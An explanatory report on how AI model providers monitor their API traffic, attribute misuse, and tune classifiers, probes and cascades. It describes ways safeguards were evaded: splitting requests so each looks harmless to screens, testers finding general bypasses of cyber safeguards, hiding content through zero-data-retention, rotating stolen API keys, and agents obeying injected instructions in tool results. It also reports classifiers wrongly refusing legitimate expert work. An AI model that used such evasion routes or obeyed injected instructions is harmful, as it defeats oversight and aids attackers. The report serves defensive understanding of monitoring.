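# How AI model providers detect and attribute misuse from their own API traffic

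## What misuse monitoring is and who does it

Misuse monitoring is how AI companies find and stop customers who use their models for crime, espionage, propaganda or violence. They can do this because the strongest models run on computers the companies control, where they can record, measure or screen every question and answer. Companies can't monitor models that anyone can download and run privately, because they never see the traffic.

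A *model provider* is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, or Google with Gemini. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. *API traffic* here means all requests to a provider's model and the answers it returns, including those from chat apps and coding tools. *Telemetry* is everything the provider records about use, including the text of requests and answers, sign-up and payment details, and *metadata*, which is data about a request other than its text, such as its time, network address, account and volume.

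### The path of a request

A request is a short packet of text. The sample in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, has four parts: a secret key that identifies the paying customer, the name of the model, the message ("This is a test"), and an optional code for the individual user the program is serving. The provider's servers check the key and pass the message to the model, which writes its answer a fragment at a time. Screening software can examine the incoming message, the answer as the model writes it, or the stored record afterwards. Most users never notice, but OpenAI may delay an answer to a user it suspects while it runs extra checks, and if the check fails, the user receives no answer.

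How much a provider knows about a user depends on how that user reaches the model. Someone with a ChatGPT or Claude account is a direct customer, and the provider has their email address, account history, and perhaps payment card details. A business that builds a product on the API is also a customer, but the provider doesn't know the business's own users. If a company sells a language-tutoring app to ten thousand learners, all their messages reach the provider under the company's single API key.

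The optional code in the sample request deals with this. OpenAI calls it a safety identifier and recommends using it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to scramble each username or email address into a fixed string, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI can then block one offender and leave the rest of the app running. Some businesses reach the model through another intermediary, and a well-run one passes the codes along, as the software company Vercel does for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*). A *proxy service*, in the sense that matters for misuse, hides the real user by reselling model access, often through many accounts.

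Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out other companies' models on their own machines, and their rules differ on who monitors for misuse. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the policy for Amazon's model-rental service, Amazon does not share with Anthropic any requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that it retains for abuse checks. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* requires customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic before they can use the same model. Microsoft does not share its customers' prompts with OpenAI, and Microsoft employees review what its systems flag, so Microsoft is responsible, at least initially, for catching misuse of the OpenAI models it rents out.

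Some business customers also have a contract term called *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after serving them. Automated screens still run on each request, but investigators cannot go back and read the conversation. This matters because some serious risks become visible only when someone views several interactions together, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps for review any images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

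### What providers look for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts eight months of cases into seven areas: hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance of people such as dissidents, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model through its answers). Lists of misuse usually also include planned violence and child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI covers at length elsewhere. Some of these kinds of misuse are much easier to recognize from the text of a request than others.

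Known images of child abuse are about as plain as it gets. A computer can reduce any image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compare it with the fingerprints of images that child-protection specialists have already identified. OpenAI does this partly with a library from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and adds a classifier for images nobody has catalogued, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). (A *classifier* is an automated screen that scores a request, answer or conversation for a type of misuse.)

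Cyber attacks and weapons work are harder to detect because defenders and researchers ask many of the same things that attackers do. A request to find the weak point in a server may come from an attacker or from the engineer responsible for fixing it. OpenAI runs a special access programme for life scientists whose legitimate work needs a less restricted model, which suggests that their requests overlap considerably with those of people seeking to cause harm. Violence is similarly difficult because people also bring it up in fiction, in history homework and in anger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside the rest of a long conversation.

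Some misuse involves ordinary writing and code. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. The model's output for such an operation may be an ordinary social media post. Scammers ask for friendly messages in fluent English. The surveillance cases in Anthropic's report include systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and much of the code for such a system would presumably look like any other database work.

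*Illicit distillation* is the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a rival model without permission. Unlike other kinds of misuse, it harms the provider first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. A single question in such a campaign could be a school algebra problem, so the evidence is in the volume and pattern of requests.

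### Misuse, accounts and actors

Providers have to determine whether suspicious traffic is misuse, which accounts belong together, and who is behind them. These three conclusions rest on different evidence, but readers can easily mistake them for one finding because published cases tend to present all three as settled.

A provider judges whether conduct is misuse by checking it against its own usage policy. Investigators match traces such as shared habits, timing or payment details to identify an *account cluster*, a set of accounts they judge to belong to one operation. *Attribution* is a judgement about who is behind the operation. It can stop at an online persona or go on to identify a person, an organisation or a state, and investigators usually give it a *confidence level* of low, moderate or high.

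Providers sometimes need evidence about who is behind an account before they can tell whether it is being misused. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes a cluster of accounts that wrote comments claiming that new AI data centres raise families' electricity prices. Many Americans believe this and are free to use ChatGPT to argue it. OpenAI banned these accounts because they appeared to be working together covertly, probably from China, which a reviewer could not have told from a single comment.

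Any screen misses some misuse and also produces *false positives*, harmless items that it wrongly flags, such as a novelist's murder scene. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. How much trouble this rate causes depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is misuse. Because nearly all traffic is innocent, even a screen with a low false-positive rate can easily flag more harmless items than real misuse, so a flag on its own is weak evidence against anybody.

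Investigators used to treat skill as a clue when attributing an attack, reasoning that only a well-funded state service could run an elaborate intrusion. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable. In one of its cases, a politically motivated hacker using stolen API keys sustained a campaign against several victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Stolen keys also make attribution harder because the name on the account is a victim's. Anthropic gives the actors it follows neutral labels, such as GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), so its investigators can track a group before they know who it is. They described one GTG-20006 operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Without naming a government agency, they called their attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard,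 a known Russian hacking group.

### Who does the work

Software screens the traffic first because there is too much for people to review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, some specially trained and others given only written instructions. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalising harmless users.

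Cost affects the order of the later steps. Tobias Peyerl, who leads a group within OpenAI's investigations team, describes the team's work in his talk *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Cheap classifiers run over very large sets of data, alongside embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Other tools group the results into patterns. More expensive reasoning models then grade what is left, and a person does the final review. Peyerl allows for more automation against fraud and scams, where there are many cases, but wants a human involved whenever a case may go to the police.

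Enforcement reviewers handle flagged accounts. At OpenAI, they read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. Reviewers also check the automated systems. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early Anthropic statement, described regular audits of the company's classifiers and a queue of borderline cases for human decision. Google's Trust and Safety team combines automated scanning of Gemini traffic with manual checks, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

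Threat-intelligence investigators try to reconstruct an operation, while reviewers check whether a flagged account broke the rules. An investigation may start with a rumour on a hacker forum, an odd spike in one account's activity, or a run of suspiciously similar posts on social media. The OpenAI team, which Peyerl calls small, includes former law enforcement officers, people who used to work on chemical or biological weapons, engineers, geopolitical analysts and psychologists. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now search the data for them, and the team is trying to have a draft report ready when an investigator wakes up.

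Providers use what investigators learn to update their screens. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to catch the most dangerous actors. Automated safeguards and investigators had both helped find those accounts. Providers also share some findings outside the company. A *threat report* is a provider's public account of misuse it found and stopped. It may list *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as a domain or network address, that others can search for in their own records. A *referral* is a provider's own decision to tell the police or another authority about a user.

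### From first disclosure to routine reporting

OpenAI and Microsoft made their first joint disclosure on 14 February 2024. The investigation ran in almost the reverse order of today's, because the actors were identified before OpenAI looked for their accounts. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups and other hostile actors. Microsoft collected activity from computer infrastructure it knew some of them used and passed the leads to OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that OpenAI had closed accounts tied to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly been translating, fixing code and looking things up, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited extra help.

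That assessment is now out of date. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report covered a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of actor it investigated. According to Peyerl, OpenAI now publishes roughly quarterly, and in 2026 it published reports in February, June, August and October.

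OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also shows how much can happen outside a provider's records. One of its two cases was a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre had recruited local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that much of what it published seems to have been their own research, written without AI.

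## What a provider can see, and whose activity it is

A provider's records leave out much of a misuse operation, but they can be detailed about the part they cover. Each record supports some conclusions about the user, but it also has innocent explanations that an investigator has to rule out before accusing anyone.

### What each record supports

The text of prompts and answers is usually the most informative record. It shows what the user wanted and often who they are, because people paste in their work. One scientist described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme, and told it to keep the description of the toxins vague.

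A conversation can look more or less alarming than the activity behind it. A China-based company used Claude to play thousands of fake people on more than 20 dating apps, and its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation showed that the company had advertised the service as fully human. Another user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. Taken individually, the tender documents, supplier searches and requests for quotes all seemed mundane.

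A *tool call* is a model's request to run a program, search the web or open a file. The provider sees the request and whatever result comes back to the model, so it can tell what the model did for the user as well as what they discussed. In an espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, Claude looked for unknown flaws in security equipment by making thousands of calls to a decompiler, which turns finished software back into something like its source code. A security company testing its own products could produce similar calls. The group also tried to break into the same equipment at several government organisations, which was stronger evidence against it. Some calls go to outside services, and the provider may never learn what happened there. OpenAI warns its customers that such services keep data under their own rules.

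Uploaded files show what a user possesses. A match with a known image of child abuse is strong evidence, and Anthropic checks for such matches on the products it runs itself. A stolen customer database is more ambiguous, because a consultant investigating the theft for the victim might upload the same file. Files can also outlast conversations. OpenAI's API keeps them until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

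Timing and volume help show whether a person or a program is sending the requests, and whether an account's use has changed. Anthropic compares spikes in activity with typical account use. A spike may mean a stolen key, but it may equally mean a product launch or a large overnight job. The dating-app company sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but a popular, honest companion app might send as many. Regular working hours can suggest a time zone, though less reliably now that agents run on schedules. The Chinese-speaking group's agents, for example, kept collecting documents while their owners were away.

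A network address gives a rough location and identifies the company that runs the network. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI uses the address partly to detect unusual logins. But a login from a new country may mean that the user is on holiday or uses a VPN (virtual private network), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. Many people in one office can also share an address. A bird-flu researcher outside the United States reached Claude through a rented American server, so the address pointed to the wrong country. The rented server was not suspicious in itself, because much ordinary business software runs on rented servers.

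Chat apps and websites also reveal the user's browser, operating system, device identifiers and time zone. Two accounts that use the same device probably belong to one person, or to two people who share it. These details are less useful when the traffic comes from an API customer. A request from the language-tutoring company would normally come from the company's server, so the provider would learn nothing about the learner's phone.

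A sign-up email address shows that somebody controlled a mailbox, and a company domain suggests where they work. The bird-flu researcher used a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username, as do plenty of people with nothing to hide. Email addresses are also easy to replace. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which suggests that many users treat accounts as disposable. Not all of those bans involved crimes, since the total covers breaches of several sets of rules, including limits on where people may use Claude.

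Payment details are harder to invent because a bank or card company has usually checked the holder's identity. But they identify the payer, who may be the user's employer or parent, or someone whose card was stolen. OpenAI may keep transaction records for accounting and disputes after a user deletes an account, so a payment can remain traceable after the conversations are gone.

OpenAI recommends that businesses send end-user identifiers but doesn't require it. It also warns that an identifier does not carry over between its APIs or sessions, so a business has to send it again each time. A business can use Anthropic's *Create User Profile* to register an individual user, or a company to which it resells Claude, and to add a name, a country and the date the customer joined. These details are all optional, and Anthropic describes them as details "as the platform states them", so their reliability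 depends on the business that supplies them.

A repeated identifier suggests that one person sent all the requests carrying it, although a team might share a login. OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives developers access to many companies' models, warns them that if they don't send identifiers, one user's misconduct can get everyone on the account blocked.

### How long the records last

Investigators can compare a new request with earlier ones only if someone has kept the earlier ones. The three companies publish different retention periods for their business services. These appear in OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and the abuse-monitoring pages for Google's Gemini API and its cloud platform.

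| Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm; no fixed limit |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for text, up to 7 years for classifier scores |
| Gemini API, direct from Google | 55 days | No separate period |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | No routine logging for misuse checks | Up to 90 days, prompts only |
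| Claude Fable and Mythos, and recent GPT models, on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | No separate period |

Anthropic can keep classifier scores for five years after it deletes the conversations they were based on. An investigator who returns to an account after four years may see that a classifier flagged it but be unable to check whether the classifier was right. Google Cloud's logs for most Gemini models contain flagged prompts but not the answers, so a reviewer can see what somebody asked for but not whether the model helped. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

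Chat apps keep more, because users want to return to old conversations. ChatGPT conversations stay until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep them. It may keep data from banned accounts for longer, with no fixed limit. Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to flagged chats from individual subscribers as to those from businesses.

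A 30-day window is short for some kinds of misuse. In a five-week campaign, the earliest requests are deleted before the last ones arrive, unless a screen flagged them at the time.

### What zero data retention and cloud resale hide

Under zero data retention, OpenAI's investigators don't have the conversations, but they still have account, billing and usage records, because only content is excluded from storage. OpenAI's existing automated checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they can't connect a suspicious request with earlier ones.

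People have used this gap deliberately. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life-sciences researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content. Its developers did their own work with Claude outside that service, which is presumably how Anthropic could describe the platform in detail. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the researchers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention.

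On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made data retention a condition of using its strongest models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on every platform that offers them, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was concerned about misuse that is visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that the automated systems flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

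OpenAI took a different approach, saying in August that it could probably serve its most advanced models to businesses safely without keeping their data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Its system, Private Safety Processing, searches for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details.

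OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then store their content in encrypted form, which human reviewers can't read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Many of its customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking, found the 30-day rule difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Software will search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and alerts will go straight to the customer without needing review by an Anthropic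 employee. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal business with zero data retention. The 30-day minimum still applies to everyone else, including on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to its *Covered Models* list in November.

Both systems suit a bank that wants to know whether a thief is using its API key. They are less useful if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the people who can read the evidence work for that customer. OpenAI can still act on an alert, but it can't check the customer's explanation against the conversation unless the customer agrees to share it.

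Cloud resale divides the evidence between companies. Amazon keeps the records of Claude requests made through Bedrock, so when someone uses Claude both directly and through Bedrock, Anthropic holds only the records of their direct use.

Google leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models on its cloud, but it has added exceptions during 2026. An earlier version of Google Cloud's monitoring page listed only certain Claude models as requiring logging. The current version also lists four families of OpenAI models (GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna). Customers can avoid the requirement only if the model's maker offers zero data retention and approves them for it.

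### Stolen keys and shared accounts

All of these records are tied to an account, but the person using the account may not be the person who opened it. An API key works for anybody who has a copy. Customers often accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, where criminals search for them. According to Anthropic, thieves can resell stolen keys, use computing power at someone else's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's.

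The politically motivated hacker mentioned earlier, a French speaker whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker found keys that their owners had exposed in public software packages, then alternated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. One stolen set of about 140,000 records included people's political opinions.

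The owners' names, email addresses and payment cards were genuine, and only the activity was out of character. Because the hacker used several keys, each owner's records would have contained only part of the campaign.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, stole AI keys belonging to one of their targets from its software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an online identity platform. The key's owner could have lost it even with excellent security, because the theft happened at a supplier.

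A provider is most likely to detect this kind of theft if it knows what the key's owner normally does. If a shop's customer-service bot starts scanning other companies' servers, somebody has probably stolen the shop's key. Anthropic said it monitors business traffic partly because stolen credentials are difficult to detect without a record of normal behaviour. Zero data retention removes much of that record, so it can also make the theft of a customer's own key harder to detect.

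Proxy services cause a different mistake by making many people look like one. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The account had been created with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used, and its traffic went through American servers that hid its origin. Investigators traced the logins to proxies that a banned group of mass-produced accounts had also used. This evidence might have suggested a single virologist trying to avoid detection.

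In fact the account was a relay for a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of these customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft the entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experiments, doses and statistics. The application came from a state-associated infectious-disease laboratory and described planned work with live viruses in high-containment facilities.

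The research aimed to identify the viral genes that switch off one of the body's defences against infection. That knowledge could help someone weaken a virus, perhaps for a vaccine, or preserve its ability to cause disease. Claude's classifiers did not block the work, partly because the application's stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm.

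The random email address and hidden location were evidence about the reseller and showed almost nothing about the scientist, who may not have known how the reseller obtained its access. The evidence about the scientist was in the text, which described the laboratory and the planned experiments. An investigator who combined the two would have wrongly described a single person with the scientist's knowledge and the reseller's habits. The message count would have been just as misleading, since most of those messages presumably had nothing to do with viruses.

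Some people don't know which company's model they are using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a proxy network used in its effort to copy Claude. The customers thought they were talking to Kimi. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but those locations did not show where the customers were.

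Because each signal can mislead in its own way, investigators need several that agree before they can say who was using an account.

| Signal | What it can support | What the provider may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The user's aim, and sometimes their job or employer | Their real intent, and what they did with the answer |
| Tool calls | What the model did for the user | Whether the owner of the target gave permission |
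| Uploaded files | What material the user has | How they got it |
| Timing and volume | Automation, or a change in how someone uses the account | Who set up the automation, or why use has changed |
| Network address | A rough location and the network's operator | The user's location behind a VPN, proxy or rented server |
| Device and client details | A link between accounts on one device | Whether people share the device, and any device behind a business's server |
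| Sign-up email | Control of a mailbox, and sometimes an employer | The real name of someone using a disposable address |
| Payment | Who paid | Who wrote the requests, and whether the payer agreed |
| End-user identifier | Which requests from a business probably share a user | Users without an identifier, and whether the business's details are true |

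## Screening requests and conversations

Investigators read only a tiny fraction of a provider's traffic, and classifiers pick out much of that fraction. A flag's reliability depends partly on the classifier and partly on how rare the misuse is.

### What a classifier reads

The simplest classifier reads only the request. It can block an explicit request for a nerve-agent recipe before the model answers, but it can't check the answer. A second classifier can read the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic used a pair like this to screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, until testers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless when a classifier read it alone.

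Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. Testers who tried to break both systems found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new one. They found only 15 such weaknesses across the two systems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

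OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, gives similar evidence for screening both prompts and answers. On a difficult set of biology examples, OpenAI's screens caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases (their *recall*) when they read both, compared with 87.7% for prompts alone and 89.7% for answers alone.

A cheaper method uses the model's own internal calculations. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

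p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes x to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

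A probe could flag a harmless conversation because of an oddly high score on one token, so Anthropic smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. In a long document, averaging the scores can hide a single harmful passage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Their new designs use the highest score in the text instead of the average. Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes for cyber misuse to Gemini.

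### From score to flag

The provider flags a message when its score crosses a *threshold*. Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1, and a burglar's question about a lock scores 0.9 while a locksmith's scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the burglar's question. But if a second burglar words the question more mildly and it scores 0.6, the provider can catch it only by lowering the threshold so far that the locksmith's question is flagged too.

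A provider can choose a threshold by first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their test thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then looked at how many attacks got through. Kramár and colleagues looked for the threshold with the lowest total error on a separate set of examples, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic.

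A screen that takes little compute can use a low threshold if its flags only send traffic to a better screen. Engineers call this a *cascade*. In Anthropic's version, a probe scores every exchange, and a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, checks those with high scores. The final score is a nearly equal blend of the two. In December 2025, Anthropic tested this cascade on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, alongside the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges that the second stage checked.

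Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged immediately, and a larger, general-purpose Gemini model judges the rest. In one test, the cascade used the Gemini model for only 8% of cases and still made fewer errors than either the probe or the Gemini model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

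OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 conversations in two stages. The first checks only whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity, so a student's homework on viruses could well go through to the second. There, a model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also uses probes that can pause an answer partway through while this check runs.

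Human review comes after automated screening. OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts as well as for messages, and an account that crosses one may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, warns that customers can lose access while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity above set thresholds. The guide says this will occasionally happen to people doing legitimate security research.

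### Why most flags can be wrong

When misuse is rare, even an accurate screen can flag far more harmless conversations than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. Its screen catches 95% of the malicious conversations, or 950, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations are therefore malicious.

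Now add a second screen that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second screen | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The second screen makes human review practical. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 8,400 hours to read everything the first screen flagged, but only about 155 hours to read what is left after the second. However, the second screen misses 95 cases in addition to the 50 missed by the first, and more than half of the conversations that reach a reviewer still involve no misuse.

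Some kinds of misuse are more common than this. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new answers to past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI estimated from these results that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This figure counts bad answers rather than malicious users, but if malicious conversations were that common, about one in 13 flags from the first screen in the example would be correct.

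The base rate also differs between groups of accounts. If 1 in 100 conversations from some group were malicious, about nine in ten of the same screen's flags would be correct. This gives providers a reason to be stricter with accounts they already suspect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model would refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. The benefit depends on good grounds for suspicion, since the higher base rate doesn't apply to an account suspected only because of an earlier false flag.

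### When two screens make the same mistakes

The second screen's 1% is the least certain number in the example. It has to hold for the conversations that the first screen got wrong, which are likely to be the hardest harmless ones to judge. Suppose both screens flag too many mentions of poison, and many of the first screen's false flags come from murder mysteries. If the second screen wrongly keeps half of the false flags, reviewers receive about 50,000 innocent conversations along with the 855 malicious ones, and fewer than 2% of the flags are right. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, all 100,000 false flags remain.

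A provider needs to test the second screen on conversations that the first has already flagged. Murder mysteries are rare in ordinary traffic, so a provider that tests on that traffic could easily overlook how the second screen handles them. Misuse that the first screen misses needs a separate check, because it never reaches the second.

Screens that work differently may make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that several classifiers gave to attempted attacks. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe did with a separate classifier, although all had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and it used less computation. The comparison used attacks, so it is weaker evidence about whether the screens also disagree over harmless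 conversations.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that a request that gets past one safeguard is less likely to get past the other.

### How well deployed screens perform

Cunningham and colleagues published costs and refusal rates for four versions of Anthropic's weapons screen. The last column shows the number of serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

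| Version | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The paper compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025. Most of that drop came before the new designs, since the more recent version of the old pair already refused only 0.073%. The clearest gain from the final version is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power of the cascade without a probe, although it refuses slightly more traffic.

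Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the refusal rate overstates the false-positive rate. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, half the rate in the invented example. At that rate, a screen covering only one group of weapons would wrongly refuse 50,000 of every 100 million requests. Providers also run screens for other harms, and each adds its own false alarms.

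The average rate of false alarms also doesn't show which users receive them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of those from a much harder, expert-level set. A screen that most customers never notice could therefore be almost unusable for a professional chemist. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so Anthropic's later screens may wrongly flag specialists less often.

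Cybersecurity has a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues point out that attackers' requests resemble those of defenders and, to some extent, everyday programming. This may help explain why OpenAI's screens for GPT-5.6 had a recall of only 80.6% on difficult cyber examples, well below the biology figure. OpenAI built these tests from borderline cases, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples, so recall on ordinary misuse could be higher.

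OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate with those figures. It said its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that this could inconvenience harmless users. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the extra blocking was useful. In September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including some that didn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

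Recall on a fixed set of examples is also weak evidence of how well safeguards hold up against people who keep trying. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds, and in every round it found general methods of getting past the cyber safeguards, often within hours. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI showed them the safety model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to block the methods they reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

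### When harm builds up over many steps

AI agents are harder to screen than single questions because a harmful task may involve dozens of ordinary-looking steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by the Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), tested whether 17 screening set-ups could detect harm in such tasks, and at what point they did. The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work.

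In some transcripts a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent on their own. In others the user is honest, but an email or another tool result contains a malicious instruction that the agent obeys. Most of the set-ups gave each message they checked a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the first score to reach the threshold counted as the flag.

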